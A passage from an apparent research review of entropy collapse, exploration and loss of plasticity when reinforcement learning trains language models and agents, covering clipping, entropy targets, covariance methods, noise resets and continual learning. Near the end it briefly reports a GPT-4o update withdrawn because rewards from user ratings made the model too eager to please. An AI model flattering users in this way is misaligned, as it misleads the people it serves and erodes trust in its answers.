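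### Does better performance cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to the relation between entropy H and a model's test performance R:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

Cui and colleagues report that the curve fitted 11 models from four families, trained with three algorithms and no measures to preserve entropy. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73 percent and the models made 76 percent of their eventual gain.

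For example, if a = 0.3, b = 0.8 and entropy starts at 0.6, the model starts at 25 percent accuracy. Accuracy is 45 percent when entropy has fallen by 73 percent, and it reaches its ceiling of b − a, or 50 percent, when entropy is zero. After that 73 percent fall, accuracy can rise by only five more percentage points, however long training continues.

Cui and colleagues fitted a and b to the first 36 steps of training and predicted performance over the next 200 steps with an error of about 1 percent. Both constants hardly depended on the algorithm and changed predictably with model size, which made it possible to forecast the ceiling of larger models from smaller ones. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives a relation of the same form, but only for a particular shrinking learning rate and an ideal policy that always earns full reward.

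The curve describes what happens when nobody intervenes, so it may still be possible to improve performance without losing entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, measured a model's entropy before training and then used an adjustable entropy bonus to keep it near that level. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition kept rising and overtook that of an ordinary run whose entropy had collapsed.

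The curve also implies that accuracy rises whenever entropy falls. Jin and colleagues found a rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy of −0.89 on a coding benchmark, which fits the curve, but correlations of +0.42 on AIME 2024 and +0.63 on a test of instruction following, which do not. The curve probably fits ordinary runs well because entropy and accuracy both change fastest at the start of training. Two quantities that do this will trace a smooth curve even if neither causes the other to change.

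### The two halves of clipping

PPO and GRPO can make several updates on one batch of answers. For each token, they compute the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. If the token has a positive advantage, the update stops raising its probability once the ratio passes 1 + ε_high. If it has a negative advantage, the update stops lowering its probability once the ratio drops below 1 − ε_low. Both ε values are commonly 0.2.

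These limits mostly affect unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20 percent, because probabilities can't exceed 1, but a token at 0.01 reaches the upper limit at just 0.012. The upper limit therefore tends to lower entropy by holding back unlikely tokens that did well, while the lower limit tends to raise it by restricting how far unlikely tokens that did badly can fall.

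The effects of clipping are hard to separate from those of learning when the rewards are real. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models on random rewards unrelated to the answers. Such rewards push entropy up as much as down on average, so any steady trend has to come from clipping. With both limits at 0.2, entropy fell, which means the upper limit had the stronger effect. Loosening the upper limit raised entropy and loosening the lower one reduced it, as their theory predicts. Entropy fell under random rewards in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families.

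The bias depends on the model usually having one dominant token. Before training, the top token in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had a probability of at least 90 percent at 78 percent of positions. After 360 steps, this was true at 92 percent of positions. When Park and colleagues instead started from random weights, with all tokens about equally likely, entropy stayed roughly constant.

If an agent's environment changes so that rewards no longer depend on its actions, more training with the usual limits will probably narrow its behaviour further, even though the agent often fails.

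Park and colleagues then trained models on real mathematics rewards. In a 3-billion-parameter model, entropy still fell without the upper limit, but less than with it. In a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the upper limit raised average pass@32 on four benchmarks from 53.5 to 58.5 percent and barely changed average accuracy, which went from 38.0 to 38.2 percent. Removing the lower limit instead reduced pass@32 to 50.2 percent and accuracy to 35.6 percent. These results are averages of three runs, and pass@32 varied by about 3 to 5 points between runs, so its gain is more convincing than its loss.

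### Old samples and narrow training data

Updating repeatedly on the same batch speeds up whatever change in entropy is already under way. Jin and colleagues compared one, two and four updates per batch. Extra updates made entropy fall faster with the usual clipping limits, and rise faster with a looser upper limit, under which it was already rising. They increased reward on the training problems, but improved average accuracy on mathematics tests by less than one point and lowered pass@64.

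However, rewards alone can cause collapse, without old samples or clipping. Xu and colleagues also trained a model with just one update per batch, so the ratio in the clipping rule was always 1 and neither limit ever applied. Entropy still fell almost exactly as it did with eight updates per batch. The single-update run used a learning rate nearly three times as high, so the comparison provides little evidence about the speed of collapse.

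Entropy collapse is worse when the training data has fewer or less varied problems. When Jin and colleagues trained models on subsets of a 17,000-problem collection, smaller subsets led to lower final entropy. At most subset sizes, similar problems also led to lower entropy than randomly chosen ones. A model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on all 17,000, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the difference in entropy.

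Entropy also fell more on problems like those in training than on unfamiliar ones. A model may therefore still vary its outputs more on a new kind of task than on an altered version of a familiar one, although Jin and colleagues didn't test altered tasks.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

An agent has to respond to what its environment returns, unlike a mathematics model, which writes its whole answer without interruption. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, trained agents in five text environments. Pass@1 and pass@8 both rose in ALFWorld (household chores) and WebShop (online shopping). In the three puzzle environments, Sokoban, FrozenLake and Sudoku, pass@8 tended to fall during training, while pass@1 rose slightly at best.

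They attribute the difference to how familiar the text is to the model. The agent sees a Sokoban board as rows of symbols such as # and _, which rarely appear in ordinary writing, while ALFWorld describes rooms in English. If a model can't tell where the box is, it will struggle to predict what another move would do, and training mostly reinforces the few move sequences that happened to succeed.

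Their remedy, SPA, teaches the model about the environment before reward training starts:

1. Add the coordinates of the player, boxes and goals to each board.
2. Let the model play, describing the current state and predicting the next one before each move.
3. Replace its descriptions and predictions with the true states, and fine-tune the model on the corrected records.
4. Train the model with PPO as usual.

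The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, in percent.

| Training | Sokoban pass@1 | Sokoban pass@8 | FrozenLake pass@1 | FrozenLake pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 47.3 | 17.2 | 49.2 |
| Reward only | 25.6 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 30.7 |
| Coordinates, then reward | 52.7 | 53.9 | 27.6 | 34.8 |
| SPA | 59.8 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 75.0 |

Coordinates alone accounted for most of the improvement in Sokoban but little of it in FrozenLake, where learning to predict states helped more. Rewarding correct predictions during reward training worked less well than teaching the model to predict states beforehand. In Sokoban, the model rewarded for correct predictions reached 44.5 percent on pass@1 and 50.0 percent on pass@8.

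The collapse was less consistent across models than it appears in this table. Reward training reduced pass@8 on FrozenLake for all four small models that Chen and colleagues tested, but on Sokoban it raised pass@8 for two of them and left a third almost unchanged. SPA also doesn't clearly preserve variety. On FrozenLake, the SPA-trained agent had learned the game much better, but it still gained little from repeated attempts. Its pass@8 was only four points above its pass@1, and it failed a quarter of the boards in all eight attempts.

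### When entropy erupts

Entropy doesn't always stay low in agent training. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained agents in ALFWorld and WebShop with GRPO and a related method, GIGPO. Entropy often fell at first, then rose sharply, and then repeatedly fell and rose, a process they divide into three phases.

In the first phase, the agent learns the required format. A model learns little about a particular tool's exact syntax from pretraining, so early training mostly moves probability from malformed commands to valid ones. The share of valid actions quickly levels off near its maximum, and entropy falls.

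Entropy erupts in the second phase because successful and failed attempts have become so similar. Two attempts at buying a shirt may use the same commands and differ only in the colour selected, so the network represents them in nearly the same way. An update that makes the failed attempt less likely then also makes the successful one less likely. Li and colleagues show that the average log-probability of the attempts in a group changes at a rate proportional to

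Σ A(j) × c(j)

where A(j) is the advantage of attempt j and c(j) measures how closely its gradient aligns, on average, with the gradients of the whole group. If a success has A = 1 and c = 2 and a failure has A = −1 and c = 3, the sum is −1. The attempts become less likely on average, even though one of them succeeded. Valid attempts were the likely ones after the first phase, so the covariance turns negative and entropy rises.

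In the third phase, the flatter policy produces more varied attempts. Their gradients interfere less, so the successful attempts become more likely again and entropy falls. As the agent favors them more, its attempts become similar again, which creates the conditions for the next eruption.

Repetition and hallucination appear during the eruptions because the updates take probability away from valid attempts without directing it towards any particular alternative. Some of that probability goes to low-quality text that the model already had a small chance of producing. These small changes add up in long attempts. If the chance of a serious mistake at each token rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, the chance of writing 300 tokens without one falls from 74 to 5 percent.

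Li and colleagues sampled 1,024 attempts from each of several checkpoints. During eruptions, the agents repeated more sentences and more often selected product attributes that weren't on the page. Failures had raised entropy, but the agents mostly produced degraded text instead of searching for other ways to do the task.

Some of the damage lasts. If an attempt full of repeated sentences still ends with the right purchase, it earns a reward, so training reinforces the repetition along with the purchase. In one small Llama model, reward in WebShop fell to zero after an eruption, and training never recovered.

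To reduce the interference, Li and colleagues added a small classifier that learns to tell successful attempts from failed ones using the model's internal representations. Training the classifier and the model together makes the representations of the two kinds of attempt more distinct. This reduced the eruptions and sentence repetition. It also raised that Llama model's WebShop success rate from zero to 79.7 percent, but raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate only from 77.0 to 80.1 percent. The improvement supports their explanation, but the classifier might also help by teaching the model to recognize success.

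### What the remedies change

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes five versions of the search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The agent's developer tried several remedies in turn, so it is a useful case for comparing them.

Versions 2 and 3 used an entropy bonus. Entropy still collapsed when the bonus was small, and a large bonus raised entropy until the text became incoherent. Verma found no bonus size that worked throughout training, because the pressure towards collapse changed while the bonus stayed the same.

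The bonus is harder to use in language models because their vocabularies are large. If 100,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of one in a million, the model picks one of them 10 percent of the time.

An entropy target removes the need to choose a fixed bonus. In Jin and colleagues' version, the bonus applies only while entropy is below the target. Its strength grows slightly after each step below the target and shrinks after each step above it. Entropy still dropped sharply at first, but then recovered and fluctuated around the target. The main weakness is that the target sets only average entropy, so varied wording can satisfy it as easily as varied solutions. Someone also still has to choose the target.

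For version 4, Verma used Clip-Higher, a change introduced with DAPO that raises the upper clipping limit, usually to 0.28. This lets each update raise the probability of unlikely but successful tokens further. The agent's entropy still collapsed, but later. In the mathematics runs by Jin and colleagues, the same change prevented collapse and raised entropy, so its effect depends on the task and the other settings.

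More entropy from Clip-Higher doesn't necessarily mean more exploration. In an 8-billion-parameter model studied in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Clip-Higher made entropy spike between steps 10 and 80, and performance later levelled off while entropy stayed high. At step 20, the high-entropy positions often contained words such as "wait" and "perhaps", but by step 80, formulaic words such as "so" and "let" had become much more common there. Clip-Higher also has no effect when training makes only one update per batch, because the clipping limits never apply.

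Version 5 combined Clip-Higher with Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues. Clip-Cov skips the update on a small fraction of the tokens with high estimated covariance, in this case one in 5,000. The swings in entropy shrank, and entropy then drifted from about 0.73 to 0.64 by step 750. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on one set of simple factual questions and by 5.6 points on another. These single runs can't show how much of the improvement came from Clip-Cov, because other settings also changed and version 5's entropy stayed at more than three times the first version's starting level.

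Cui and colleagues also proposed KL-Cov, which penalises changes from the earlier policy on high-covariance tokens instead of skipping those tokens. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of an open-source training library, compares both methods with GRPO and Clip-Higher. The figures are percentages averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
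| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

After entropy levelled off under plain GRPO, it was more than ten times higher under KL-Cov. The larger model gained most on hard competition problems, scoring 36.8 percent on AIME 2024 with KL-Cov, compared with 21.8 percent with GRPO. These results are also evidence against treating the fitted curve as a fixed trade-off between entropy and performance, because the models performed better with more entropy left.

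Covariance limits can also fail. Yu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter run with Clip-Cov broke down, and Verma reports a later Clip-Cov run in which the agent's response length collapsed. The low correlations that Hao and colleagues found also suggest that Clip-Cov often skips the wrong tokens.

Another approach estimates the entropy change from each token's update and reweights the updates so that the changes cancel. Xu and colleagues multiply the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ, with

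λ = (D − U) / (D + U)

where U is the total estimated rise and D the total estimated fall. If D is 3 and U is 1, λ is 0.5, and both totals become 1.5. This works with a single update per batch and needs no bonus. But it only holds entropy where it is, so an agent already in a corner would tend to stay there. If nearly all updates lower entropy, λ is close to 1 and the model learns very little from them, including from its ordinary successes.

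Some methods can speed up entropy collapse by giving larger advantages to tokens at high-entropy positions, which is meant to encourage exploration there. Hao and colleagues found that this makes entropy change faster in whichever direction it is already going, so once entropy began to decline, it fell faster than under plain GRPO.

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* changes the baseline that GRPO subtracts from each reward. On problems the model usually fails, the baseline is 0, so failures have no effect and the rare successes become more likely. On problems it usually solves, the baseline is 1, so successes have no effect and the remaining failures become less likely. This guards against both entropy collapse and entropy explosion on a fixed set of problems.

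However, when a change makes the model's usual response fail, the first rule replaces the second once the success rate falls below the threshold. Failures then no longer make that response less likely, and the model shifts away from it only if an alternative succeeds.

### Damage or sharpening?

Researchers disagree about whether low entropy after training is a problem. Verma argues that it can be "productive sharpening", since some of his runs improved as their entropy fell. Yu and colleagues found higher token entropy in wrong answers, which gives this view some support because removing errors will then tend to lower entropy.

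The evidence that losing entropy harms a model comes mainly from tests that allow several attempts at each problem. Park and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with 15 combinations of clipping limits. On a set of school math problems, entropy was strongly related to pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, but had no clear relation to average accuracy.

Jin and colleagues also found that GRPO made the model more confident in its mistakes. Before training, the model gave clearly higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its incorrect ones. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap between them, and the effect was stronger in runs with more severe collapse. The model's probabilities therefore became less useful for spotting its mistakes.

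Yu and colleagues propose a definition that would settle part of the dispute. They reserve the term "harmful collapse" for cases where a model loses distinct correct strategies and also does worse over many attempts or on unfamiliar problems. Settling on one way of wording a solution doesn't count, and neither does giving up wrong answers. By this definition, the same fall in entropy could be harmful in one model but not in another.

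But the definition assumes that wrong answers stay wrong. This is true of mathematics problems, but an agent's environment can change. In the folder example, writing anywhere except /workspace was an error until /workspace became read-only. Training that removed this error would have looked like pure sharpening on every test run before the change, but it would have removed the behavior the agent needed afterwards.

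## What happens when training resumes after a change

When an agent's weights start updating again after a change, two obstacles can prevent recovery. The agent may no longer try the actions that would now earn reward, so the updates have nothing useful to reinforce. Or it may try them, but its network has lost plasticity and barely learns from the results. Both obstacles produce the same flat reward curve. One way to tell them apart is to make the agent try alternatives again without otherwise changing its network. If it then learns the new task, its network still had enough plasticity, which suggests that the obstacle was a lack of exploration.

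### Recovery with different kinds of exploration

In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) trained PPO agents on a task, changed the environment without notice and kept training them. Some agents used plain PPO, and others added one of ten exploration methods. NoisyNets puts random noise into the network's weights, RE3 gives a bonus reward for reaching varied situations, and ICM gives one for surprising results of the agent's own actions. The table shows how many million steps, on average, agents needed after the change to reach 95 percent of maximum performance.

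| Added exploration | A different key opens the door | Harmless lava becomes deadly | A walking robot's thigh gets longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 2.56 | 3.40 |
| NoisyNets | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.69 |
| RE3 | 1.21 | 0.90 | 4.32 |
| ICM | 1.57 | 7.58 | 4.18 |

NoisyNets shortened recovery time in all three cases, while ICM roughly tripled it when the lava became deadly. Balloch suggests that ICM may steer agents away from a change that their own actions didn't cause. The averages leave out runs that failed to learn either task, and individual runs often differed a lot.

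In another test, deadly lava became harmless, which opened a shortcut. As in Sutton's maze, the old route still worked, and some agents never found the new one. NoisyNets did badly here, though it did well elsewhere. Most methods, including plain PPO, had a recovery time of 20,500 steps in every run, probably because their reward never dropped. Recovery time can therefore fail to distinguish an agent that misses a shortcut from one that adapts at once.

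### When shrinking noise looks like a worn-out network

When actions can take any value in a range, as a robot's joint angles can, PPO usually has the network output an average action μ and adds random noise with a standard deviation σ, which training also adjusts. This "Gaussian policy" explores through the noise. Once actions near the average do best, training shrinks σ. When σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the share of actions that land more than 0.5 away from the average drops from 62 percent to about one in 1.7 million.

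Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, show that shrinking noise also destabilises the updates. For a single action dimension, the update depends on how the log-probability of a sampled action a changes with μ:

d ln π(a) / dμ = (a − μ) / σ²

A typical action lies about σ away from the average, so this gradient is about 1/σ in size. Differentiating again gives the curvature, −1/σ², which measures how fast the gradient changes. If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the gradient grows about tenfold and the curvature a hundredfold. Plain gradient descent typically becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds two divided by the largest curvature, so the largest stable learning rate falls by a factor of 100.

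A Gaussian policy with little noise can therefore change in large, erratic steps, whereas a softmax policy that puts almost all its probability on one action hardly changes. But in both cases the agent has almost stopped sampling distant alternatives.

Grieco and colleagues prove that, for PPO with a neural network, the gradient grows at least as fast as 1/σ as σ shrinks, and the largest curvature at least as fast as 1/σ². The proofs assume that certain factors in the bounds don't shrink with σ, which would cancel this growth. In training runs, the factors in the gradient bound neither vanished nor exploded, but the researchers had no efficient way to estimate those in the curvature bound.

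According to a third theorem, as σ shrinks, the large curvature becomes confined to at most as many directions as the number of action dimensions times the batch size. This may be one reason for poor learning, because the other directions contribute little. But in the robot-arm runs described below, this limit is about 172,000, far more than the policy network's roughly 6,700 weights, so the theorem doesn't restrict anything there.

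The predictions were tested on a simulated robot arm, which was trained 30 times with the noise σ reset to its starting value every 500 iterations. Within these cycles, the gradient grew like 1/σ^1.24 on average and the curvature like 1/σ^2.20, close to the theory. By the same fits, though, the curvature at a given σ was about nine times as high in the tenth cycle as in the first, and the gradient about twice as high, so something else in the network was changing that resetting σ didn't undo.

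### A second look at the slippery ant

The best-known evidence for loss of plasticity in PPO comes from Slippery Ant, a test that Dohare and colleagues used in their 2024 *Nature* paper. A simulated four-legged robot learns to walk while the friction of the floor changes every two million time steps. Ordinary PPO's performance eventually collapsed. Changing the settings of Adam, the optimizer, delayed the collapse, and adding a penalty on large weights (L2 regularization) prevented it. Adding continual backprop as well, which keeps replacing a small share of little-used units with fresh random ones, gave the best results.

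Grieco and colleagues repeated these runs with 100 random seeds and recorded σ. The two methods that prevented collapse were also the best at keeping σ from shrinking. The researchers then trained ordinary PPO but forced σ to take the same values over time as in the runs with L2 regularization. The reward was about the same as in those runs, although nothing else protected the network.

The advantage of continual backprop also disappeared when the researchers switched off the action noise for testing. Agents trained with continual backprop then earned about 20 percent less reward than those trained with L2 regularization or with the copied noise schedule. The earlier comparison had tested agents with the noise on, and the amount of noise differed between training methods.

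Another experiment let σ shrink as usual but reduced the learning rate in proportion to σ². This prevented the collapse, but reward levelled off slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the other methods. Smaller steps keep the updates from ruining the policy, but they don't make the agent try other actions again. The steps may also have become too small for the agent to learn each new floor in time, so lack of exploration may not be the only cause of the lower reward.

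### The arm with a locked joint

In the most direct test, the agent controlled a simulated arm with seven joints and had to move the arm's hand to a given position and orientation. Grieco and colleagues trained the agent for 5,000 iterations with 30 seeds, then locked the arm's base joint and trained for 500 more. Each iteration covered about 98,000 time steps, spread over 4,096 simulations. In one condition, they reset σ to its original value of 1 when they locked the joint. In the others, they did not reset σ and used an entropy bonus of strength 0, 0.001 or 0.01.

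After its noise was reset, the agent solved the new task within about 100 iterations. A stronger entropy bonus also helped, but it widens the noise gradually, while a reset widens it immediately.

The researchers tested one policy from each condition on a real arm, choosing the run with the median simulated reward after 100 iterations. Each policy had to reach the same 50 targets. On a score with a maximum of 0.1, the policy with reset noise averaged 0.045. The other three averaged −0.009, −0.012 and −0.013, in order from the strongest bonus to none. The reset-noise policy's lead is far too large to be due to chance differences between targets, but testing one policy per condition gives little evidence about how much training runs differ. All the learning took place in simulation, so the test shows that the recovered behaviour works on hardware but doesn't show that a real arm could safely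 relearn by moving at random.

The reset changed σ but none of the network's weights, so the network could still learn the new task. Much of what looked like lost plasticity therefore came from too little noise. Wider noise both makes the agent try distant actions again and steadies the updates, and the experiment doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

It also doesn't show that the network learned as fast as a fresh one would have, because the researchers didn't train a fresh network on the locked arm for comparison. The pretrained policies came from the runs with a noise reset every 500 iterations, so these networks had already relearned with wide noise several times. The researchers also knew when the joint locked, but an agent in use would need something like a change detector to time the reset.

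### When the network itself stops learning

Lost exploration can't explain every case of lost plasticity. Dohare and colleagues also found plasticity loss in image classification, where a network learns from labelled examples and has nothing to explore. Abbas and colleagues had already reported it in 2023 in agents that switched between Atari games, and they linked it to shrinking gradients and inactive units.

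Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input is negative in every situation, the unit always outputs zero and passes back no gradient, so its incoming weights stop changing. Researchers call this a dormant neuron. In *Reward Inflation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted dormant neurons in agents trained on eight simulated movement tasks. After ordinary training, the share of neurons that were dormant ranged from 40 percent on HalfCheetah, a running task, to 77 percent on Humanoid.

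Reward inflation multiplies every new reward by a factor that slowly grows, for instance by 2 percent every 100,000 steps. After a million steps, the same success brings a reward about 22 percent larger than at the start. This keeps gradients from fading as the agent improves. The agent also learns from stored experiences that keep their old, smaller rewards, so recent experiences affect learning more.

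Lee and colleagues tested whether inflation helps after a change by rewarding HalfCheetah agents for running forwards for a million steps and then for running backwards. Eight runs with 2 percent inflation recovered faster over the next 200,000 steps than eight without it, but the two groups later performed about the same. The difference over the whole period after the switch was barely significant (p = 0.044).

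These agents used soft actor-critic, a method with a built-in entropy target, so they had probably not stopped exploring. The test is therefore better evidence of how fast they learned from the new reward than of whether they started exploring again.

Lee and colleagues don't claim that fewer dormant neurons caused the faster recovery. In their main HalfCheetah runs, 2 percent inflation lowered the dormant share only from 40 to 38 percent, while ReDo, which resets dormant neurons, lowered it to 12 percent. On Humanoid, ReDo cut the share from 77 to 35 percent, but the average return fell from 5,826 to 5,494. The share of dormant neurons therefore doesn't reliably predict how well an agent will learn.

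Strengthening the learning signal can also make an agent settle too soon. In a small grid world with a nearby goal worth 0.25 and a distant one worth 1, 19 percent of agents without inflation ended up preferring the nearby goal, compared with 94 percent of agents with an inflation rate of 50 percent. When the agents reduced their random actions more slowly, these figures fell to zero and 59 percent.

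### PPO and DQN after repeated switches

*Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares PPO with the value learner DQN in a grid world where an agent collects mushrooms in two areas. At first, purple mushrooms in the top area earn 4 and everything else loses reward. After 250,000 steps, only orange mushrooms in the bottom area are worth collecting, and the rewards keep switching back and forth. The agent isn't told when the rewards switch and sees only the squares around it.

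Over 30 runs, DQN's reward declined only slightly with time, while PPO did worse and worse as the switches continued. L2 Init, which pulls the weights towards their initial values, completely stopped PPO's decline. Ordinary L2 regularization largely stopped it too, as did Shrink & Perturb, which shrinks the weights and adds a little noise.

This could be a loss of plasticity, but lost exploration would produce the same pattern. DQN normally keeps taking a small share of random actions, while PPO can stop trying alternatives almost entirely. The successful remedies don't show which explanation is right. Weights near their initial values usually give fairly even action probabilities, so L2 Init may have preserved exploration, much as L2 regularization preserved σ in Slippery Ant. Tang and colleagues compare the agents by reward. Recording how often PPO tried the neglected area after each switch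 would help distinguish the two explanations.

Memory helped more than any of the remedies for lost plasticity. PPO with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, didn't decline and performed nearly as well as a search program that knew the position and value of every mushroom. Even adding a running average of recent rewards to the input slowed ordinary PPO's decline. With this record, the policy can learn a separate response to each set of rewards instead of overwriting one with the other.

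### Varied training helps at first

Practice on many tasks might also prepare an agent for change. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, using a grid world where the agent must combine objects in the right order to make a target object. They trained PPO agents on ten sets of tasks in a row. Each set combined n floor plans with n kinds of recipe, for values of n from 1 to 256.

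The more varied the sets were, the less performance dropped at each switch. With n = 256, agents started each new set at about the success rate they had reached on the previous one, but then improved very little. They finished the third set at 79 percent and the tenth at 81 percent. With n = 16, agents finished the first set at 69 percent and the tenth at 94 percent.

With the most varied sets (n = 256), agents reached 77 percent on the first set when they trained on it, but 93 percent when Seth and colleagues tested them on it again after the tenth. This means the sets weren't simply too hard. The agents were still learning what the sets had in common, but not the details of the current set.

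The network doesn't seem to have stopped learning altogether. Continual backprop didn't fix the problem, and neither did replaying earlier tasks, giving each set its own output layer, using a larger network or switching to a transformer. Seth and colleagues suspect that the features an agent learns first bias what it learns later. They measured success rates, mostly with three runs per setting, so a narrowing of the agent's choices could also be part of the cause.

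### Keeping alternatives outside the network

An agent could also store alternatives instead of rediscovering them. Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, describe a system called TeLAPA that does this for a sequence of navigation and object-handling tasks:

1. Train a policy on the current task with PPO.
2. Make many copies with small random changes to the weights, and keep roughly 256 that still do the task well but behave differently from one another.
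3. When the next task begins, pick a varied group of policies from all the archives and train each one briefly on it.
4. Continue training from the policy that shows the most promise.

Over 20 runs, TeLAPA averaged a success rate of 71 percent, compared with 59 percent for a single policy that kept training. When old tasks returned, TeLAPA needed 3.35 million steps to regain good performance, compared with 6.55 million for the single policy. The confidence intervals for these recovery times overlap, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Resetting the optimizer at each new task made little difference, with a success rate of 58 percent and a recovery time of 5.91 million steps.

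Saving only the best policy for each task was less effective, with a success rate of 53 percent and a recovery time of 5.49 million steps. Lillo and Cheney also compared policies that had all done well on an earlier task. In 35.5 percent of task pairs, the best policy on the earlier task was not the best starting point for the later one.

TeLAPA took 30 percent more time than ordinary continued training and used about 53 gigabytes of memory, although its networks are small. It also needs a signal when a new task begins. If the task changes without one, the archive is useful only once something else triggers the agent to use it.

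L2 Init had a success rate of only 18 percent in this comparison, even though it had stopped PPO's decline in *Forager*. Pulling the weights back towards their starting point keeps a network flexible, but can also prevent it from learning a hard task well.

### Language models that keep training

The language-model experiments in the previous section tracked entropy under fixed rewards, so they don't show what a model does when the answer it gives most often stops earning reward. Nvidia's ProRL project in 2025 came somewhat closer to testing this. Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following.

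A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, which helped preserve variety but eventually held back learning. The researchers therefore replaced the reference from time to time with a more recent copy of the model and reset the optimizer. Unlike resetting a robot arm's noise, this allows the model to move further, but it still starts from the current policy, including any narrowing that has already happened.

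ProRL measured exploration using pass@k. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. But the training added abilities without making old answers wrong, so it didn't test whether the model could abandon a settled response. To test this directly, researchers could train a model until its entropy is low and then reverse the reward for its usual solution.

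Some companies already retrain products on what users do after release. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how it uses policy gradients to train the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It releases new versions of the model several times a day and collects fresh data from each one. In the company's example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and making no suggestion earns zero.

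With these rewards, a suggestion is worth making if users accept it more than a quarter of the time. But if programmers start to want a kind of edit they used to reject, the model can learn this only if it still offers that edit occasionally. Cursor reported that its new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them 28 percent more often. These figures are a clear improvement for users, but they don't measure how often the model still makes suggestions it predicts users will reject.

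### Why keep learning, and why freeze

Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed argue that an agent should never stop learning. Their "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, so everything an agent knows is an approximation. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that such a world appears to change unpredictably even if its underlying rules stay the same. An agent that meets only a small part of the world at a time can do better by adjusting to that part than by looking for one policy to suit every part.

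Forager offers some support for this. When Tang and colleagues stopped their agents from learning halfway through a run, reward fell for every type they tested, including the recurrent one. Afterward, the DQN and PPO agents without memory could collect mushrooms effectively only in the area that had been giving reward when learning stopped.

Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines his proposed design, in which every component learns continually and each weight has its own learning rate, which the system also learns. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says catastrophic forgetting,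 the loss of old skills during new training, is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop.

The 2026 experiments are less encouraging about existing methods. Continual backprop didn't restore improvement in Seth and colleagues' most varied tasks. In a harder version of Forager, where new kinds of mushroom keep replacing old ones, every version of PPO levelled off early and stayed well below the search programs.

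Developers also have practical reasons to freeze a model's weights. A frozen model stays the same as the one they tested before release, while every update could introduce new faults. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too eager to please. The company said a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

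An agent that resumes training can also forget earlier tasks. In Lillo and Cheney's experiments, a single policy that kept training lost about 70 percent of its performance on tasks it had already learned. TeLAPA recovered faster but still lost 63 percent.

Exploration can also cause harm once an agent is in use. A simulated arm can safely make thousands of bad movements, but a real one might hit someone. A coding agent that tries a new command on a customer's server might delete files. Developers can avoid some of this by retraining a separate copy in a simulator or test environment, as Grieco and colleagues did with the arm, and releasing the new weights only after testing them. Between updates, the released agent can adapt only through its context.

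## Frozen agents in repeated-choice tests

A frozen agent can change its behaviour only through its context. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write its policy as

π(a | o, C)

where a is the action, o the current observation and C the context. To check that an agent really learns this way, Run and Ding propose comparing its choices under two different histories, each of which should move them in the direction it supports.

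### Training an agent to learn from its history

Run and Ding trace this approach to two projects from 2016, one by Duan and colleagues and one by Jane Wang and colleagues. Both trained recurrent networks, whose memory is a set of numbers called the hidden state. At each step, the network receives its previous action and reward along with the latest observation. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a new task, such as a bandit with unknown rewards, and clear the hidden state.
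2. Let the network act many times, so that the hidden state changes but the weights do not.
3. Update the weights to raise the total reward over all those actions.

The best action differs from task to task, so the network can't memorise one answer. It gets more reward by trying several actions, tracking the results in its hidden state and choosing accordingly. It can keep doing this after training ends. If rewards reverse midway through some training tasks, training can also teach the network to switch actions after a few failures, because switching then gets more reward.

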